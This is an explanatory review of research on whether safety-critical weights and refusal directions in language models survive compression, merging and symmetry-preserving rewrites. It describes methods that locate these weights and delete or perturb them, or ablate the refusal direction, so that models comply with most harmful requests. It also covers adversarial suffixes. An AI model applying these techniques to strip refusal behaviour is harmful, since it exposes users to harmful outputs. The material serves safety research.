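# Can the protection of safety-critical weights survive vector quantization, low-rank factorization and merging?

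## What is being protected, and what happens to the weights afterwards?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in tables called weight matrices. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have found that refusal depends on some weights far more than on others. Several safety methods therefore act on only part of the network. But the weights people download and run are often not the ones the developer tested, because someone has since rounded them, split them into thinner matrices or combined them with another model's weights, usually to save memory. A protection tied to particular weights may or may not still work after these changes.

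### Weights, layers and refusal

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx, in which every entry is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers of such matrices. A token enters the stack as a vector, and each layer adds something to that vector on the way up. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by one set of matrices, and writes to it by adding in the output of another set. In the simplified form that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give, one layer does this to the stream x of a token:

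x̃ = x + Attn(x and the streams of earlier tokens)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention block, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. The values passing through the model are its activations, which change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Safety training comes after the model has learned to predict text. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. All of them adjust the same matrices that carry grammar and general knowledge, so the model has no separate safety component. Safety covers more than refusal,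 including social bias, but most studies measure refusal because a tester can send a harmful request and read the response.

Safety-critical weights are those that, when changed, affect a model's safety behaviour more than its general ability. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama2-chat models for weights that matter for refusing but little for anything else. About 3% of the weights fitted that description. Setting them to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled from zero to over 90% and left its general ability largely intact.

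### Three kinds of local protection

A safety mask is a list of weight positions marked for protection, freezing or higher precision. For example, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) scores every weight for its importance to fairness and safety, keeps the top scorers at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. Such a mask can cover a large share of the model's weights. The paper's main experiments keep 60% of them at 16 bits, and its smallest mask keeps 20%.

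A protected direction is a vector or subspace, in activations or weights, that a safety method tries to keep intact. The best-known candidate is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and, at a chosen layer and token position, subtracted the average activation on the harmless instructions from the average on the harmful ones. If r is this difference and r̂ is the same vector scaled to length one, replacing every activation x with x − r̂r̂ᵀx removes the component of x along r. This stopped 13 open chat models from refusing most harmful requests, while adding r made them refuse harmless ones. A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, though steering along any of them leads to much the same trade-off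 between refusing and over-refusing. A method that protects one vector may therefore not protect all of refusal.

The remaining kind is an edit to chosen matrices. Wang and colleagues find the layer where a model's internal states for a safe and an unsafe answer differ most, then retrain only the output matrix of that layer's MLP. They need only one adversarial prompt with a safe answer, plus a penalty for changing how the model responds to an ordinary question.

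### How the weights get rewritten

Expressing a model's weights through other numbers is a reparameterization. It is exact if the outputs do not change and lossy if they do.

Rotation and rescaling don't change what the model does, apart from tiny arithmetic differences. Elhage and colleagues point out that this holds for rotating the residual stream as long as one also rotates every matrix that touches it. If R is the rotation, a matrix W that writes to the stream becomes RW and a matrix V that reads from it becomes VRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity, the two rotations cancel. Rescaling multiplies the weights into a unit by a constant and divides the weights out of it by the same constant. Compression tools use both to even out extreme values before rounding.

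Scalar quantization rounds each weight separately to one of a few allowed values, sixteen at 4 bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the common version, in which a block of neighbouring weights shares a scale and each weight becomes a small integer code. The restored weight is roughly scale × code. The rounding error E is the quantized matrix minus the original, and if every weight goes to its nearest allowed value, no entry of E exceeds half the gap between values. Many tools deliberately depart from nearest rounding. They run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and choose the quantized values that change the layer outputs least.

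Vector quantization rounds weights in groups. It replaces each group of, say, eight weights with the index of the closest codeword, an entry of eight numbers in a shared codebook. Every group with the same index therefore gets the same eight numbers. With 65,536 codewords, an index takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight, plus the storage for the codebook.

Low-rank factorization replaces a matrix with the product of two thinner ones. Using factors of 4,096 × 512 and 512 × 4,096 in place of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix reduces the number of entries from 16.8 million to 4.2 million. The product can equal the original only if the original has rank 512 or less, so in practice compression methods use the factors that best reproduce either the matrix or its outputs on sample text.

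Merging combines models fine-tuned from the same base. A fine-tuned model's task vector is its weights minus the base model's weights, and the simplest merge scales several task vectors and adds them to the base weights. The aim is to combine the models' skills without further training, and the merged model is no smaller than the originals.

### Who rewrites the weights

The main reason to compress a model is to save memory. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that a 4-bit copy takes about a quarter of the space of the full-precision (16-bit) original and is nearly as capable. The copy fits on a laptop or a phone where the original would not. Kaya adds that a third party often makes the copy by running a single command.

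*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads from the site, the largest for sharing open models, rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. It also reports that individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models now steer much of what ordinary users can run. A Hugging Face report from later in the year, quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models, behind the Qwen family and Google. However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributes only 4% of the site's downloads to models derived by quantization, compared with 21% to models derived by fine-tuning. These figures cover only Hugging Face, and programs such as Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine,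 keep separate registries.

Weights can also be altered several times in succession. The Darwin models are merges of existing reasoning models, and by April 2026 their official versions had about 33,000 downloads, according to *Darwin Family* (2026). Quantized copies from one volunteer had about 45,700, and other third-party copies had another 17,900. Most downloads were therefore of merged weights that a third party had then quantized.

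Little of this leaves a record. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, the file format that most local programs use, and found none that documented the full software environment used to produce its files. The results may also go unchecked. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran all 305 eligible files from 15 model lines in the official Ollama library and found seven that solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Rebuilding five of the seven from the original weights gave tensors identical to the published ones, so the recipe was at fault in those five. If a file that cannot write a one-line function gets through, one that refuses slightly less often will too. A developer's safety mask helps only if the volunteer who runs the quantizer has a copy and a tool that accepts it.

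### Three senses of "survive"

Whether a protection survives a rewriting can mean three different things.

- *Reference* survives if someone holding the mask, the direction or the record of the edit can still locate the protected thing in the new weights.
- *Content* survives if the protected values are unchanged within a stated tolerance. The tolerance matters a good deal: zero rules out all rounding, while half a rounding step lets through every case of rounding to the nearest value.
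- *Behaviour* survives if the model still refuses what it refused before and does not newly refuse harmless requests.

Suppose a toy model adds two signals, a and b, with weights 2 and −1, and refuses a request if the total exceeds 1. A harmful request produces a = 1 and b = 0.6, so the total is 1.4 and the model refuses. A harmless request produces a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, so the total is −0.2 and the model answers. A safety mask protects the weight in position 1, which is the 2.

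| What the rewriting does | Stored weights | Total on the harmful request | Reference | Content | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, −1 | 1.4 (refuses) | holds | holds | holds |
| Rounds the protected weight to 1 | 1, −1 | 0.4 (complies) | holds | fails | fails |
| Swaps the order of the signals and rounds −1 to −2 | −2, 2 | 0.8 (complies) | fails | holds | fails |
| Swaps the order, halves signal a and doubles its weight | −1, 4 | 1.4 (refuses) | fails | fails | holds |

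After a swap, the mask still lists position 1, which now belongs to the wrong signal. Anyone who knew of the swap could correct the list, so whether the mask can still be matched to the right signal often depends on whether the person who rewrote the weights recorded the change.

The same separations occur in real networks. The rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe preserves behaviour while changing the individual numbers that a mask selects. Wei and colleagues froze the 48% of weights that scored highest for safety in Llama2-7B-chat, then fine-tuned the rest on 50 ordinary instructions. The frozen weights kept their positions and exact values, but the model still fulfilled 91% of harmful requests, the same share as with nothing frozen. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning opens new routes around the old safety mechanism. Compression differs from fine-tuning, but it also changes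 the weights outside the mask, so keeping the protected values intact does not guarantee that behaviour is preserved there either.

### Measuring refusal

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils; a lower rate is safer. Some test sets contain plain requests, and others wrap each request in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal. Deciding what counts as fulfilment is difficult. Wei and colleagues look for stock refusal phrases and count an attack as successful if none appears. This takes little compute, but it wrongly counts a reply with neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content as a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues therefore report two scores, one based on key phrases and one from a judge model, a second language model that labels each reply safe or unsafe.

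Automatic safety classifiers can misjudge broken models, which both compression and editing can produce. When Al Hakim and colleagues applied an unsuitable 8-bit method to Gemma-7B-Instruct, the model generated only invalid or irrelevant text. Two classifiers scored it as 100% unsafe, and the researchers dropped it from later analyses. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse error. Models given safety edits of the kind Wang and colleagues propose often answered harmful prompts by repeating a single word, and classifiers labelled these replies safe. Extreme scores in either direction are therefore of little use unless someone has read the replies.

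Judges also err on coherent text. Kaya's judge marked 21% of one small model's replies as harmful, while human labelling marked 38%, largely because the replies hit a length limit just as the model began to comply. Individual labels are unstable too. Rounding three models to 8 bits left their overall rates of harmful replies statistically unchanged, but the label flipped on between 3% and 10% of prompts, about equally often in each direction. Kaya therefore compares rates over the same prompts before and after compression, and treats two builds as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies within five percentage points of zero.

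A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so whether it still answers harmless requests needs a separate test. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, and the WildJailbreak collection includes 210 harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks. Kaya used both and found a 4-bit build that complied with fewer jailbreaks than its original but also refused more of the harmless jailbreak-style requests. The 4-bit build would have seemed safer if Kaya had measured only attack success rate.

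## How are safety-critical weights found, and do the methods agree?

To build a safety mask, researchers run harmful prompts and refusals through the model, score its parts by how much refusal depends on them, and mark those with the highest scores. They have scored single weights, neurons, attention heads, directions within a matrix and whole layers. Several of these methods find small sets on which refusal clearly depends, but it is much less clear that they find the same sets. It is also doubtful whether a mask that changes with the sample of prompts is worth preserving through compression.

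### Three scores for a single weight

The simplest scoring rules come from pruning, which means deleting weights that a network can do without. Each rule needs calibration data, here harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two of the rules also need the loss L, which is low when the model gives the refusal a high probability. The gradient ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight Wᵢⱼ changes.

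SNIP score = average of |Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

Wanda score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Squared gradient = average of (∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ)²

The SNIP score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The Wanda score estimates how much zeroing the weight would change the layer's output, and it requires no gradient. In its formula, Xⱼ is the vector of values that reach input j over the calibration text, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is that vector's Euclidean length. The squared gradient, also called the diagonal Fisher information, measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the weight, regardless of the weight's size.

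The rules can disagree completely. The table gives invented numbers for four weights in one row of a matrix.

| Weight | Value | Input length ‖Xⱼ‖ | Gradient on refusals | SNIP | Wanda | Squared gradient | SNIP on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| b | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| c | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
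| d | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Weight c has the highest SNIP score, b the highest Wanda score and d the highest squared gradient. Weight d is so small that deleting it would barely change the loss, but shifting it slightly would change the loss more than shifting any of the other three by the same amount. This matters for compression because rounding mostly shifts weights slightly and seldom deletes them. Rescaling weights in ways that leave the model's outputs unchanged also changes squared gradients, but not SNIP scores.

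The last column gives SNIP scores on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Weight c scores even higher there, so it is important for answering anything at all. Wei and colleagues handle such cases with a set difference. They list the top q% of each row by safety score, then strike out every weight in the top p% by score on ordinary text:

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

With q = 50% and p = 25%, the SNIP scores in the example put weights c and a on the safety list and only c on the utility list. Removing the utility list from the safety list leaves weight a, which none of the three rules had ranked first.

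### Deleting the weights

To build their safety data, Wei and colleagues gave Llama2-7B-chat 420 harmful instructions from the standard AdvBench collection and kept the refusals. For ordinary data, they used Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and removed anything related to safety. They scored the weights on 128 pairs from each dataset, tried values of p and q between 0.1 and 90, and set the selected weights to zero. They then tested the model on 100 other harmful instructions and six question-answering benchmarks. Using only the opening judgement of each refusal ("I am sorry") as safety data gave similar results to using full refusals, so the scores may mainly reflect how the model begins to refuse.

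The set difference was essential. Deleting the weights with the highest raw safety scores ended refusal but also broke the model, whose average accuracy on the six benchmarks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the benchmarks offer two choices and the others usually offer four.

With p and q both at 5, the method deleted 2.4% of the weights. The model then fulfilled 92% of plain harmful requests, and its accuracy fell to 0.51, a loss of about a third of its original margin over guessing. A smaller deletion, 0.86% of the weights, left accuracy at 0.58, but the model still refused 94% of plain requests. Small deletions weakened safety more when requests carried adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text appended to get around refusal. None of the suffixes tested worked on the original Llama2-13B-chat. After the researchers deleted 0.93% of its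 weights, 92% of them worked, though the model fulfilled only 16% of plain requests. The 3% that Wei and colleagues report is therefore an upper limit on the deletions they considered. How many weights count as safety-critical depends on the attack and on how much loss of general ability is acceptable.

They also tried the more obvious approach of looking for the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) whose activations best separate harmful from harmless instructions. For about half of the 1,024 heads in the 7B model, a simple classifier could separate the two with over 95% accuracy. Yet at any given level of general ability, deleting the best heads weakened refusal less than deleting the set-difference weights did. Apparently, many heads carry information about whether an instruction is harmful, but refusal doesn't depend much on them.

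### Directions instead of weights

Wei and colleagues ran a parallel search over directions, using a method they call ActSVD. For each weight matrix W it works as follows.

1. Run the refusals through the model, collect the inputs X that reach W, and compute the outputs WX.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to WX. This finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the output each accounts for.
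3. Put the top r directions into the columns of a matrix U. The projection Π = UUᵀ keeps the part of any output that lies along them, and ΠW is the matrix of rank r that best reproduces the original outputs on that text.
4. Repeat the procedure on ordinary text. With Πₛ for refusals and Πᵤ for ordinary text, subtract ΔW = (I − Πᵤ)ΠₛW from W.

ΔW holds whatever is prominent in the layer's output during refusals and lies outside the directions prominent in ordinary text. In one setting for the 7B model, the researchers took the top 6 safety directions out of 4,096 and removed any part of them that lay along the top 96 utility directions. After they subtracted the resulting ΔW, the model fulfilled 71% of plain harmful requests and its accuracy was still 0.58. The 13B model's refusals were harder to remove without losing accuracy. Settings that kept its accuracy at 0.60 or above raised the rate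 to between 30% and 41%, and the one that reached 91% lowered accuracy to 0.52. The figure of 2.5% of ranks is again an upper limit, corresponding to fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in the 7B model.

If some directions in the weights belonged to safety alone, a defender could preserve safety by keeping later changes away from them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's, decomposed the difference, and kept its top k directions as the candidate safety subspace. They also repeated the exercise with models tuned only on safe answers. Next they fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems, and separately on harmful answers. They projected each resulting update Δ onto the subspace and added only that part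 back:

W_new = W_aligned + PₖΔ

One control used k directions drawn at random from the same decomposition, and the other used the top k directions of a random matrix.

The share of an update's squared size inside the subspace, ‖PₖΔ‖²/‖Δ‖², grew in proportion to k. The growth was the same for the candidate subspace and both controls, and for useful and harmful updates. Harmful training therefore showed no tendency to follow or avoid the alignment directions. But the part of the maths update in the top directions improved maths more than a random part of equal size did, and the part of the harmful update in those directions likewise increased harmfulness more.

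Removing the top directions was no more selective than removing random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then deleted the part of the update that lay in the top directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did with random directions, while maths ability fell faster. They also compared useful, harmful and safety updates in pairs, and the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

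These results conflict with ActSVD less than they might seem to. Wei and colleagues' result depends on excluding the directions that matter for ordinary text, which Ponkshe and colleagues do not do. Wei and colleagues also subtract components from a finished model, while Ponkshe and colleagues filter the updates from new training. A model can need a component to refuse even if harmful training can succeed without changing that component, which would fit with the failure of Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment. But a defender who protects the top directions of the alignment update is protecting directions in which any change has a large effect, and there is little evidence that those directions are specific to safety.

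### Noise, neurons and circuits

Later searches changed either the score or the unit. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, object that a SNIP score assumes each weight will change in proportion to its size. Their alternative, Expected Safety Impact, is

ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ|

Here θᵢ is a weight, and σ(θᵢ) is a standard deviation used to approximate how far the weight is likely to move. A model has only one value per weight, so σ is presumably calculated over the group of weights around it. S is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the response to a harmful prompt is safe. Normally no gradient could pass from the judge back to the weights, because the model picks discrete tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each token with a weighted mixture of tokens and match the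 two models' vocabularies wherever they share a token. The formula averages the gradient over prompts before taking the absolute value, so a weight that helps refusal on some prompts and hurts it on others can get a low score. SNIP avoids this by taking the absolute value before averaging.

To compare the scores, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top-ranked weights, which resembles rounding more closely than deletion does. They added noise to 1% of the weights of Llama3-8B-Instruct and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. The rate rose from 15.3% to 59.1% when the weights were chosen by ESI, 37.6% by SNIP, 36.8% by Wanda and 15.6% at random. Since the same amount of noise had such different effects, the rankings must differ considerably. However, Qi and colleagues do not exclude weights that matter for general ability, and the comparison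 reports only attack success, so some of ESI's lead may come from weights that matter for more than safety.

Their highest-scoring weights were concentrated in the middle layers of ordinary models, especially in the attention block's value matrices, which determine what information attention passes along. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, these weights were in the MLPs of late layers. Wei and colleagues had found that safety and utility weights were more separate in MLP layers than in attention. These findings are compatible, because a matrix may matter a great deal for both safety and everything else.

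Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, searched for whole neurons and channels. They scored each channel by multiplying how much its activation varies over the calibration text by the squared length of the weights that read from it, then compared its safety and utility scores. They classed about 1.3% of the units in Llama2-7B-chat as exclusive to safety. Deleting these units raised attack success without a system prompt from 18% to 84%, while average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. They put about 71% of the units in a "complex" category, which they say serves both safety and utility. This category contains every unit left over from the other groups, so its size is weak evidence that so many units serve both.

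The two 2024 papers reach different conclusions about freezing. Li and Kim froze the safety units and the most important 6% of complex units, then fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on Alpaca. Attack success on AdvBench reached 3.0%, against 5.3% without freezing. For Llama3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on Dolly, the figures were 51% and 61%. Freezing reduced the damage in both cases, but with Dolly most of it remained. Wei and colleagues also saw some benefit when they trained on ten examples, but it disappeared at fifty unless they froze about two thirds of the weights. Qi and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that safety declined by less than 1% over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning that avoided the sensitive weights. The training set-ups differ too much for these figures to show which search method found the better set of weights.

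*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a compact mechanism. It learns which parts of the model to keep instead of scoring them one at a time. Each attention head and MLP neuron gets an on/off switch, and gradient descent adjusts the switches by treating the jump from off to on as if it were a smooth slope. For safety, two sets of switches are trained together, one meant to leave a small circuit that refuses harmful requests and the other a large remainder that fulfils them. Training penalizes the circuit's size and any overlap between the two.

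In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons had an attack success rate of zero on both test sets. In a separate test, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9% and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69.7% to 64.2%. The circuit for Qwen3-8B was larger, with 0.87% of the heads and 9.1% of the neurons.

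The removal result is more convincing than the small circuit's score of zero, which could also come from refusing everything or producing nonsense. Yu and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere in the paper, where they attribute one very low attack rate to the model's collapse. The experiment shows that a small circuit is enough to avoid harmful replies, but calling it sufficient for safety would also require evidence that it still answers harmless requests.

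### One method, ten datasets

All these searches depend on a sample of harmful prompts. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that a real safety region should not change when the sample does. They ran each of four existing methods on ten datasets, one from the method's original paper and nine sampled from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions. The datasets held 128, 200 or 2,000 examples, depending on the method.

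They measure overlap by intersection over union, the number of items in all ten sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if no item appears in every set. The methods include SNIP and Wanda, which they treat as one method with two scores, and SafeNeuron, which selects rows or columns of matrices. Another, NLSR, works on LoRA weights. LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving a weight matrix unchanged and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it.

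| Search | What it selects | Overlap of ten sets | Overlap after removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama and Qwen | LoRA weights | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | LoRA weights | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| SafeLayer | Consecutive layers | No stable range found | No stable range found |

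The ranges cover different models and cut-offs. For SNIP on Llama2-7B-chat, the overlap rose from 0.29 when each set held the top 1% of weights to 0.42 when each held the top 9%.

Ten-way overlap is a strict measure, because a weight drops out of the intersection if even one dataset doesn't select it. An overlap of 0.29 among ten sets of equal size means that the weights common to all ten make up between 31% and 80% of each set. Random sets of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. SNIP therefore finds a recurring core, while the other weights it selects vary between datasets. The Mistral sets are less stable, since at most about 9% of each can be common to all ten. Some of that instability may come from LoRA itself. Many pairs of thin matrices have the same product, so two training runs can arrive at similar updates through different entries.

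The fall in the last column is more troubling. Li and colleagues subtracted the same utility set from all ten safety sets, which can lower the overlap only if utility weights were more common among the weights the safety sets shared than among the rest. Many of the shared weights were therefore also important for ordinary instructions. Subtracting utility weights let Wei and colleagues damage refusal without wrecking the model, but it leaves the part of the mask that depends most on the choice of prompts.

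Agreement can also be an artefact of sampling. With SafeNeuron on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the overlap after utility removal seemed to stabilize as the researchers added datasets, and the last of the nine PKU samples lowered it by only 3.3%. When they used the PKU samples first, adding the original paper's dataset at the end lowered the overlap by 23.7%. The nine samples had agreed largely because they came from one source. A developer who checks a mask by resampling the same prompt collection will see reassuring agreement for the same reason.

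The safety-critical weights a method finds also depend on the type of harm. Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered one category, such as drugs, cybercrime or violence. For SNIP and Wanda, categories with more similar wording gave more similar sets of weights, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations rest on only ten pairs of categories, so some could be due to chance. For SafeNeuron the correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.28.

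SafeLayer, which is meant to find a run of consecutive layers responsible for safety, failed at an earlier stage. Its first step compares the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions, which begin to diverge in the middle layers. Li and colleagues reproduced this result with all ten datasets. The second step locates the exact range by multiplying the weights of candidate layers by a constant and counting how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model then refuses. The original evaluation code was unavailable, so they wrote two versions, one based on key phrases and one on a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human. Neither reproduced the published counts. On new question sets, the refusal count for Llama 2 peaked at several different layers, so no single range stood out.

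Li and colleagues compare each method only with itself. They never compare SNIP's weights with SafeNeuron's rows, so agreement between methods is still largely unmeasured, although the noise experiment gives good reason to expect little agreement. They present their work as a test of consistency and say it does not overturn evidence that a method works in a particular setting.

### Can one small set be enough if the searches disagree?

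Two searches for safety-critical units can both be correct and still disagree, because more than one set may qualify. Suppose a model refuses whenever unit a or unit b is active. Keeping either one alone is enough for refusal, so two searches for a sufficient set could return sets with no units in common. Ending refusal would require removing both. Now suppose instead that a has to pass a signal to b for the model to refuse. Removing either one ends refusal, so two searches for a set whose removal ends refusal could disagree completely, even though the only sufficient set contains both units.

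The SafeSeek results include an example of this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the removal set contains 3.03% of the attention heads and the sufficient circuit contains 0.32%, so at least 89% of the removed heads lie outside the circuit. When Yu and colleagues restricted the search to neurons, removing 0.32% of the neurons and no heads raised attack success to 96.1%. The model thus has at least two different sets whose removal ends refusal, and a third that can avoid harmful replies by itself. Each may be part of how the model refuses, but none is *the* safety region in Li and colleagues' sense.

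This kind of substitution cannot be the whole explanation, because the weights chosen also vary with the subject of the prompts. Refusing drug requests and refusing cybercrime requests may use partly different weights, or the same mechanism may handle both while the scores reflect differences in vocabulary. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by deleting the weights found with one category of prompts and testing whether the model still refuses requests in the other. Li and colleagues compared only which weights were in each set, and left the link between overlap and safety outcomes to future work.

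The answer affects how a developer should build a mask. If the sets are interchangeable, protecting one of them might be enough, provided that the rewritten network around it still supplies the right inputs. If they serve different kinds of request, the developer needs to protect them all. That may be practical, because ten sets that each hold 1% of the weights and have an overlap of 0.29 together cover at most 2.8% of the weights. But a combined mask reflects only the prompts used to build it, and the datasets in Li and colleagues' study are mostly in English.

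## Which rewritings leave a model unchanged, and what do they do to a mask?

Many compression tools begin by rewriting a model's weights without changing its outputs. A safety mask lists positions, so this step can leave it picking out the wrong weights before any are rounded. Whether that happens depends on the kind of rewriting, and transformers allow several.

### The exact symmetries of a transformer

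The hidden neurons of an MLP have no fixed order. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reordering as a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Replacing the MLP's first matrix W₁ with PW₁ and its second, W₂, with W₂Pᵀ gives the same output. Reordering attention heads also leaves the output the same, because the layer adds up their contributions.

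Matched channels can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the model's output. In Llama-style MLPs, each hidden neuron multiplies a signal from a "gate" matrix by a signal from an "up" matrix, and a "down" matrix takes the product as input. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that one can multiply a neuron's row of the up matrix by any positive constant and divide its column of the down matrix by the same constant. The gate row has to stay as it is because its signal passes through SiLU, a function whose output does not grow in proportion to its input. The query and key matrices, which together determine the attention weights between tokens, can also be rescaled in opposite directions.

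Rotating the residual stream takes more preparation. Before each block, a normalization step (RMSNorm) divides the stream by its length and then multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale. A rotation doesn't affect length, but the learned scales belong to particular coordinates, so one must first fold them into the next matrix by multiplying each of its columns by the matching scale. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that any rotation then leaves the outputs unchanged if it is applied to every matrix from the token embeddings to the final output layer. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats the all-ones direction differently from the rest. SliceGPT absorbs that subtraction into the preceding matrices.

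An attention head allows still more rewritings. The head mixes value vectors from different tokens, and an output matrix writes the mixture back to the stream. Only the product of the output matrix W_O and the value matrix W_V matters, so replacing them with W_OG⁻¹ and GW_V changes nothing for any invertible matrix G. In a head of 128 dimensions, G has 16,384 free entries. Queries and keys had the same freedom in older designs, but many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that this leaves only a rotation and a change of scale within each pair, or 128 free numbers per head. They also prove that, outside a negligible set of special cases, two attention layers compute the same function only if these changes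 and a reordering of heads can convert one into the other. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) adds that when several query heads share one key and value head, the whole group has to change together.

### QuaRot and SpinQuant

Compression tools use these symmetries to deal with outliers. A rounding grid has to extend to the largest value, so one extreme entry widens the gaps between allowed values for all the others. Rescaling can shrink an outlier in the activations, but *DFRot* (2024) points out that this only moves the outlier to the weights. A rotation instead spreads the outlier over many coordinates.

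*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses Hadamard matrices, which are orthogonal, like all rotations, and have entries of plus or minus 1/√n. Each new coordinate therefore mixes all n old ones with weights of equal magnitude.

1. Fold the normalization scales into the neighbouring matrices.
2. Rotate the residual stream with one Hadamard matrix, with its signs randomized, and absorb the rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.
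3. Within each head, absorb a smaller Hadamard matrix into the value matrix and its inverse into the output matrix.
4. Add some rotations that the program performs while the model runs: one just before the down matrix, one across the attention heads, and one on the queries and keys.
5. Round the rotated weights, usually to 4 bits.

The rotation before the down matrix has to happen at run time because, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains, SiLU acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating before SiLU gives a different result from rotating after it, so the gate and up matrices cannot absorb the rotation.

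In *Qift*, Huang and Tsai (2026) measured the effect on 224 weight matrices of Llama-2-7B using excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows as extreme values become more common. Its average fell from 5.164 to 0.00384. In layer 30, the largest spike in the inputs to the down matrix fell from 1,295 to 57.4.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, found that the choice of rotation strongly affects a model's accuracy after rounding. They rotated Llama-2-7B in 100 random ways, all equivalent at full precision, and rounded each version's weights and activations to 4 bits. The versions' accuracy on reasoning questions differed by up to 13 points. Random Hadamard matrices did better on average but still differed by up to 6 points. SpinQuant therefore trains its rotations to minimize the rounded model's loss. An exact rewriting can thus affect how much damage the next, lossy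 step does, although both teams measured perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and question answering, not refusal.

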